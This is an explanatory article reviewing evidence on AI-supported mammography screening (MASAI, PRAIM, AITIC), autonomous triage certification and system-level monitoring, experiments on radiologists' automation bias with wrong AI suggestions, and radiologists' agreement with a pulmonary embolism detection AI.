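Screening also detected more cancers in the AI-supported group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, a ratio of 1.29. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.09 to 1.51. It excludes 1, the ratio if the rates were equal, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

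Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers are a better test, since they include tumours that the readers missed and tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The researchers made interval cancers the trial's main outcome and followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the results.

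| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so the trial met its goal, and an increase of 20% or more is unlikely.

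The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Its data are compatible with a ratio of 0.65, which would mean about 6 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, and with a ratio of 1.18, which would mean about 3 more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that earlier detection had led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screenings. The AI group did have fewer of these cancers, but the *Lancet* paper reports those numbers only descriptively. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that favours AI-supported reading, correctly calls the 12% reduction in interval cancers non-significant.

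The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) even though the fall in interval cancers was not, because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers are found at screening. It is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Using rates per 1,000 women, sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, with AI and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, without it. Most of the difference comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 0.21 fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The next screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless, because cancers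 that AI found early should be missing from the later totals.

The trial did not measure how much the single remaining reader contributed, since no group had AI reading alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that MASAI took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience.

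Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening. Lång said in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* that health services should introduce it cautiously and monitor it continuously, because its effects may differ between programmes and over time.

### What German radiologists found in examinations tagged normal

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of what a human reading adds. It included 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read each examination, and each could choose whether to use Vara's software for it. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it. Stefan Bunk, Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper.

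The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious, it checked the radiologist's decision with a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without seeing any AI marks, and the software raised an alert only if the radiologist had called a highly suspicious examination normal. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert.

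In the AI-supported group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher share than with the old CAD marks. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for cancers among the women whose alerts were rejected after two to three years of follow-up.

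After statistical adjustment, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and reading without AI found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Much of the difference in detection comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. This put more women with cancer into the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis when they discovered it.

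PRAIM corrected for this by comparing examinations with the same AI tag and the same pair of readers, giving most weight to readers who used both kinds of software. Several checks supported the method, including one that applied it to a comparison where AI could have had no effect and found almost none. But more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the correction, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also gives more reason than MASAI to ask whether the extra cancers detected were harmless. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while that of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2.

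The examinations tagged normal are the most relevant to reporting without a radiologist. Radiologists read all 154,891 of them in the AI-supported group and disagreed with the tag often enough to send 8,032 to a consensus conference and recall 1,905 women. Of these women, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer.

The radiologists found 20 cancers that the AI had missed, but they also made 1,885 needless recalls. Their reading was worth having if missing a cancer does more than about 94 times as much harm as a needless recall. Many people would accept that exchange, since a recall usually ends within a couple of weeks and a missed cancer can kill. The reading also takes time. The mean time for an examination the AI had tagged as normal was 39 seconds, so if two radiologists each spent that long, they read for about 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers.

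These figures do not give the radiologists' catch rate, because nobody knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. The tag itself may also have made the readers less alert. In the comparison group, where neither reader submitted a report through Vara's viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group. Automation bias would produce such a difference, but so would radiologists switching to other software whenever a supposedly normal examination looked suspicious. Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions can distinguish between these explanations better than PRAIM can.

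Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

### Certification to report without a radiologist

On 2 September, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received a CE certificate for "autonomous triage" in organised breast screening. A CE certificate allows a medical device onto the European market. If the AI classes an examination as clearly normal, it may report it without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations. The certificate does not cover women who come to a doctor with symptoms. Vara had already obtained certification as an independent second reader, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE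 mark for AI breast imaging software* reported, but in that role a radiologist also read the images.

Vara describes this as a first for breast imaging. Other specialties already had autonomous systems. IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in April 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in ordinary doctors' surgeries, with no clinician interpreting the images. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. ChestLink is the closer parallel, because it also clears the normal cases and leaves the others to radiologists.

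The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM, which Vara cites as an important part of its evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous triage. The article adds that Vara has not named the outside body that assessed the product. The point about PRAIM is fair, but the study is more relevant than the article suggests. Because people read the examinations tagged as normal, the study could count cancers that autonomous triage would have missed.

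The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before. Removing more than half of the examinations, nearly all from women without cancer, would more than double the proportion of cancers among the rest. Radiologists who know this may recall more women, and a screening programme would have to try the change to find out whether they do.

A Spanish study, AITIC, did try it with another company's software, Transpara. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Transpara cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the plan was for people to read only examinations that scored above 7.

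| Study | Readers for examinations with the lowest scores | Change in reading work | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One | −44% | 5.0 and 6.4 | 20 and 22 (interim result) |
| PRAIM, as carried out | Two | Not measured | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38 and 37 |
| PRAIM, calculated for autonomous triage | None | −57% | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38 and 33 |
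| AITIC | None | −64% | 6.3 and 7.3 | 48 and 55 |

AITIC confirmed that a programme could leave most examinations unread and still find more cancers. But recalls rose by 14.8%, whereas the German calculation had predicted a fall of about the same size. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the Institut National du Cancer (2026), the recall rate did not meet the test for non-inferiority. The two studies used different software and different kinds of AI support for the examinations that people read, so the Spanish result does not refute the German one, but it does show that a programme cannot assume recalls will fall.

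In a discussion of the certificate on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), Amy Patel, a breast radiologist in Missouri, asked whether the evidence and regulations were "strong enough to justify removing an actual human reader". Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, raised the concern that autonomous screening could sharply reduce the income of the many American breast radiologists who are paid by the number of examinations they read. Radiologists therefore have a financial interest in the outcome, as Vara does, but this does not make Patel's question less reasonable.

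Radiologists may also save less time than the percentages suggest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that replacing one of two readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on the total workload at Norwegian breast centres. Reading a screening examination takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the radiologists there also see patients with symptoms and carry out further tests.

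Muff does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, and each country's screening guidelines will determine whether they can. Hall reports that Lunit, a competitor, announced in late September that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm.

### ATMON: monitoring the system instead of each case

If no radiologist reads an examination, nobody can override its result before the woman receives it. Vara therefore monitors the system as a whole, the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish from checking one case at a time. The company calls its monitoring system Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON) and credits it as much as the AI model for the certification.

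According to Vara, ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point, the cut-off below which the software clears an examination. It tracks changes in mammography machines, the system's technical health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. When any of these signals moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Muff compares this to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take over. Vara does not give the limits in its announcements.

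The company also says that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require for medical devices from August 2028. But as Vara describes it, software does most of the monitoring, and the radiologists return when it alerts them. This is a form of handover, which can work only if the signals reveal the problem.

Some problems show up quickly. Suppose a site installs a new mammography machine whose slightly smoother images lower the software's scores. The share of examinations the software classes as normal might rise from 60% to 66%. In a sample of 1,000 examinations, chance would usually move the share by no more than about 3 percentage points either way, so a rise of 6 points would stand out. An average PRAIM site, which screened nearly 2,000 women a month, would reach 1,000 examinations in about two weeks.

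This kind of shift occurred when the team from the British study of Google's system ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The scores had changed enough to need new cut-offs, and the team concluded that safe use requires continuous monitoring. A system like ATMON is well suited to catching such a change, which a radiologist reading one examination at a time might never notice.

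Cancer detection is a slower and noisier signal. An average PRAIM site found about 12 cancers a month, and chance could easily make that 6 in one month and 18 in another. Final diagnosis records can also take several months to complete. More importantly, the detection rate after autonomous triage includes only cancers in examinations that somebody read. If the software clears a woman who has cancer, no recall or biopsy follows, and her cancer enters the records only when she develops symptoms or attends another screening.

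Interval cancers would reveal these errors, but they are not among the signals that Vara lists, and they are too rare to give an early warning. Suppose that a programme has 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's double-reading group, and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 2.1 per 1,000 since it adopted autonomous triage. It compares a period before the change with a period after it. Call the two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard formula for the number of women needed in each period is

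*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.00176 and *p*₂ = 0.0021, *n* is about 260,000. By the end of the second period, about 88 more women would have had an interval cancer than in the first.

An average PRAIM site would need about 11 years to screen 260,000 women. A company could reach that number much sooner by combining sites. Vara reported a total of more than 250,000 screenings a month in a press release, though The Next Web found a figure of over 150,000 on the company's newsletter page. Either rate would supply enough women within two months. The programme would still have to wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear, and combined figures could hide a serious failure at one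 site. A single site could detect a doubling of its interval cancer rate with only about 13,000 women in each period, or roughly seven months of screening, but it would also have to wait up to two years for the cancers to appear.

A smaller loss could go undetected almost indefinitely. In PRAIM's AI-supported group, radiologists found 20 cancers in normal-tagged examinations, or about 0.08 per 1,000 women screened. If autonomous triage had missed them all and every one had become an interval cancer, the interval cancer rate would have risen from 1.76 to 1.84 per 1,000. Detecting that increase would take about 4.4 million women in each period. Programmes therefore have to estimate how many cancers would routinely be missed before they stop reading these examinations, using studies like PRAIM in which radiologists still read them. Monitoring afterwards can detect a breakdown but is unlikely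 to detect these routine misses.

A programme could also ask radiologists to read a random sample of examinations the AI has cleared. This would expose a gross failure, such as the software clearing women with obvious tumours. It would reveal little about rare errors, because radiologists in PRAIM's AI-supported group found only one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations the AI had tagged as normal. At an average site, reading one in ten of the cleared examinations would find a missed cancer about once every six years.

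## Mammogram readers shown wrong AI suggestions

PRAIM could not show whether the software's "normal" tag made radiologists less alert. To test this in an experiment, researchers take images whose diagnosis they already know, make sure some of the AI's suggestions are wrong, and count how many of those errors each reader corrects. This measures the catch rate directly, which is rarely possible with hospital records.

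A catch rate alone does not show whether the AI influenced anyone. A radiologist may miss a tumour because the software left it unmarked or because it was too faint to see. Separating these causes requires the same person to read the same image with and without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for lung cancer in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, first unaided and then with sham AI results. Twelve of those results were deliberately wrong (eight false alarms and four misses).

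### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used errors that a real product had made. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers knew the right answers from pathology or three years of follow-up. They had chosen the cases so that the software missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms, making it wrong on nearly half the set. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

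On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (10 cancers) unaided and 39% (between five and six) with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the p value as 0.002. That is the lowest value the researchers' Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce with ten readers, and it requires all ten to change in the same direction, so apparently every reader got worse.

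On the false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. The catch rate with AI was therefore 39% for both kinds of error, although compared with unaided reading, the software helped readers on the false alarms and hurt them on the other kind. Readers also found the false-alarm images suspicious without AI, and the median reader alone cleared only 3 of the 14 healthy women. In one normal case, six of the ten readers marked something unaided and only two did with AI, even though the software showed three prompts. Its scores for the prompts were 35, 35 and 10, and perhaps the readers found such low numbers reassuring. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists handled the false alarms well, which is generous, because with AI they still called about six in ten of these healthy women abnormal.

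Readers' eye movements changed slightly when the software was wrong. When it missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, against 0.47 unaided. When it raised a false alarm, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, against 0.56 unaided. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false alarms. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. This may be part of the explanation, but over a 25-second reading the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain why the readers found only about half as many of these cancers. Some of them may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

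The AI round always came second, so another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by then. That would have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity, as happened here. But their gaze changed only on cases where the software was wrong, and a general reluctance would have affected other cases too. Giving half the readers the AI round first would have distinguished the two explanations.

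The case mix was also far from normal because 40 of the 60 women had cancer, and people read mammograms differently when cancer is common. In a similarly enriched set, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that radiologists without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening readers. AI support lowered their sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%, the same directions as in the British study.

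It is less clear which way the high error rate biased the result. Readers who noticed that the software was often wrong may have trusted it less than they would trust a good system at work, in which case the experiment understates the problem. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an accompanying editorial, warns that radiologists who are used to a system performing well may overlook a change after a software update.

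These results are compatible with the finding that AI increases cancer detection in whole screening programmes. Suppose that software marks 85 of every 100 cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on the other 15 falls from 71% to 39%. Readers then miss about five more cancers, all in women whose cancers the software did not mark. If the marks raise their sensitivity on the 85 by more than about 6 percentage points, they still find more cancers overall. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment with 12 radiologists in which the gains from AI seem to have outweighed losses of this kind. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), and their accuracy improved.

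### Wrong categories and the reader's experience

The best-known earlier experiment used a sham AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale from 1 (nothing found) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). The sham AI suggested the right category for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and the wrong category for 12 of the next 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) adds the average experience of each group. The last column below applies the formula for accuracy after review to the 40 test cases, on which the suggestions alone were 70% accurate.

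| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The first row compares accuracy with right suggestions (80%) and wrong ones (20%). The experiment had no unaided round, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from right ones helping. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been correct 60% of the time alone, right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. If the figure was 40%, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones took away 20.

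The paper reports the catch rate, which more than doubled with experience. The spoil rate, which matters just as much for the outcome, hardly changed, at 18% to 20%. Two of the three groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, including the wrong ones, and the most experienced radiologists were only slightly more accurate than the sham system. However, competent radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so some of the "spoiled" answers would have made little difference to a patient.

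The effect of detection software can vary with a reader's skill and experience. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in medical imaging, cites a study of older computer-aided detection in which the software raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue but lowered it by 0.145 for the six best readers. An average over all the readers would not have shown this difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, the readers misled by false alarms were the inexperienced ones. AI raised their sensitivity from 0.69 to 1.00, while their specificity dropped from 0.81 to 0.66, though the drop could be due to chance.

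Catch rates also depend on what the error looks like. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that a second reader corrected the software's false alarms for 63% of large benign calcium deposits, 46% of tiny ones and only 21% of benign masses. A large calcium deposit is easy to recognise as harmless, but a benign mass can look much like a tumour, so the reader has little evidence for overruling the software.

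Researchers can count the correct judgements that bad advice overturns if they record each expert's own answer first. Aubreville (2026) reports such an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

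### Whether explanations help

An explanation should help if readers follow bad suggestions because they cannot see how the software arrived at them. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of this among hospital clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. They read case notes and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results with it.

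| Model | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and adding explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that a highlighted bone meant the model was faulty, but two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased in this way.

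Mammography specialists did no better in an experiment with 92 radiologists and 15 mammograms, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). Each breast came with a suggested category, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could open a heatmap, and others also got a list of attributes such as the shape and margin of a mass. In a second part, everyone had the explanations, and some first watched a video about the pitfalls of AI. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, with or without the explanations or the video.

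AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study, led by the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which heatmaps did much better. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step to introduce errors. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the error in 36.1% of these cases without a heatmap and in 17.8% with one.

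There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The heatmap round came last, when the readers had already seen each image twice and had practised with the software. The researchers also altered the categories but, as far as the description shows, not the maps. If the maps still reflected the software's original answer, a mismatch between map and category could have revealed the planted error, whereas a real error would come with a matching map. Pesapane, a radiologist, told AuntMinnieEurope that "A confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive", and warned in a later column, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap can do this as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews another study, in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from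 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further improvement was not significant.

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which ought to be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

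Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's mistakes, though their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this.

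| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first answer) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with the reasoning than with the list, which may have seemed to them to cover every possibility. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Part of the advantage of reasoning came from better advice, since the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The formats were wrong on different cases, and the reasoning was wrong on only four, so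 the comparison is rough.

Another of their results suggests that many readers did not check the reasoning. When the model's diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. Readers who relied on the reasoning should have agreed less often when it was faulty, though some radiologists no doubt recognised the disease themselves and ignored the text.

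An explanation can therefore make it easier to describe an output without checking it. Suppose that software assigns a mammogram to category 4, colours a patch near the armpit and lists "irregular margin, high density". A radiologist who agrees might report "irregular dense mass, suspicious", but could write the same words after studying the margin or after only reading the list. Checking the claim requires seeing that the margin is irregular, a step that radiologists in Kaufman and Kirsh's study could not put into words. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research in which busy people used explanations selectively to justify a decision they already intended to make, or took a sophisticated explanation as a sign that the system was sound.

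Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that most explanations of AI predictions are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A radiologist might check an explanation carefully and still learn little about how the software reached its answer. When the software misses a cancer, the most damaging error in the British study, the radiologist may have nothing to check, because a map of suspicious regions does not mark a tumour that the software did not find.

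### Reading first, and other countermeasures

Pesapane advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's output and calls this the easiest protection available. The advice is sensible, since readers cannot rely on a suggestion they have not seen, but the Milan study gives it little support. When radiologists saw the AI's answer only after giving their own, they still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases. This was only slightly less often than when they saw the error first, when they followed it in 36.1% of cases. Heatmaps lowered both rates to about the same level.

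Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's output may work better against misses than against wrong categories, because the reader searches the whole image before learning that the software found nothing. The Milan study did not test this separately, but Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research on older detection software in which readers performed worse when a poor system's marks were on the screen from the start. PRAIM withheld only its safety-net alerts until after the first reading. Readers could see the "normal" tag beforehand, in the cases where a missed cancer was most likely to go unnoticed.

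The first drawback is that a full unaided reading beforehand would probably cancel the time AI saves. In the brain aneurysm study, AI cut the average reading from 179 to 136 seconds. The second drawback is that doctors who have already formed an opinion can resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made almost no difference afterwards. Radiologists already sometimes give correct AI findings too little weight.

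Even if reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's answer does not change the decision, it gives the hospital a first answer to record. The hospital can later compare that answer, the AI's answer and the final one with the diagnosis, and count how often each reader corrected an error or changed a right answer to a wrong one. It can also ask readers why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a category after seeing the AI's output sometimes did so because it showed something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason.

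*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for the more drastic option of combining independent human and AI answers instead of showing one to the other. The AI then cannot sway the reader, but someone has to settle the disagreements. Screening programmes that hold consensus conferences already have a way to do this, but a lone radiologist on a night shift does not.

The software can also withhold answers that are too uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians on cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy was 63% alone, 53% with the AI and 62% when the system withheld its uncertain answers. Withholding removed nearly all the harm to accuracy, but it increased the number of diagnoses that clinicians missed. People may take the lack of an answer as a sign that the patient is well, as the British readers seem to have done.

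Showing readers how uncertain the AI is might avoid this. At a radiology conference in December 2026, researchers presented mammography software that reports how reliable its result is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives its sensitivity as 93% and its negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, as 94.6%. Neither figure measures whether readers reject more of its errors. The 94.6% is also lower than it sounds, because in ordinary screening a test that cleared every woman would score above 99%.

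Warning people has not worked well so far. The video on AI's pitfalls did not stop wrong suggestions from misleading radiologists. In a trial Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received language-model advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

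Taib and colleagues would rather reduce misses than false alarms, because readers can dismiss some of the false alarms, and they suggest that companies set their cut-offs accordingly. However, a lower cut-off puts more marks on the screen. Readers in their study took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no prompts and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. Older detection software had already caused problems because nearly all its marks were wrong. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of its own cases. Testing could reveal that the software had begun to miss more cancers, which a radiologist who trusts it would find hard to notice, though it would not make readers more alert.

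## Lung clots: how radiologists in one hospital system accept or reject an AI's findings

Hospital records can show what radiologists do with AI in ordinary work. In experiments with planted errors, by contrast, no patient depends on the answer and the software is wrong far more often than a real product would be. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The scans came from 84,640 patients at eight sites of one American hospital system between 2012 and 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

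More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive appropriate treatment. To look for a clot, staff inject a dye that makes blood vessels look bright white on a CT scan. The radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for a dark area where a clot is blocking the dye. About one scan in ten at these hospitals was positive for a clot.

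### Alerts that arrived after the radiologist

The developer trained the AI on more than 15,000 scans annotated by experts. It gives a yes-or-no answer for each new scan. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displays a bright orange alert with the key image and a heat map of the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey mark.

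Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the AI's alert arrived (in 99.7% of cases for the median radiologist), so the alert could rarely speed up diagnosis by moving patients with clots up the queue. The AI worked mainly as a second opinion during the reading. The average time from a doctor's order to a positive diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours.

A radiologist who had already opened the scan may have found the clot before seeing the alert. The records contain only the final diagnosis, so they don't show whether the radiologist noticed the clot because of the alert.

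### What agreement rates can show

Both the AI's answer and the radiologist's diagnosis were available for 53,880 scans. Per 1,000 scans, the results were as follows.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI found no clot | 16 | 878 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results (98% if every scan counts equally). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. However, this gap would appear even without any difference in trust, because clots are rare. Of 1,000 scans, the AI flagged 106, and radiologists disagreed with 17 of those flags and with 16 of the 894 negative results. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, but flags were much rarer, so a larger share of them was rejected. The same gap appears with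 the roles reversed. The AI flagged 85% of the scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot and cleared 98% of the rest, though it had no access to their diagnoses.

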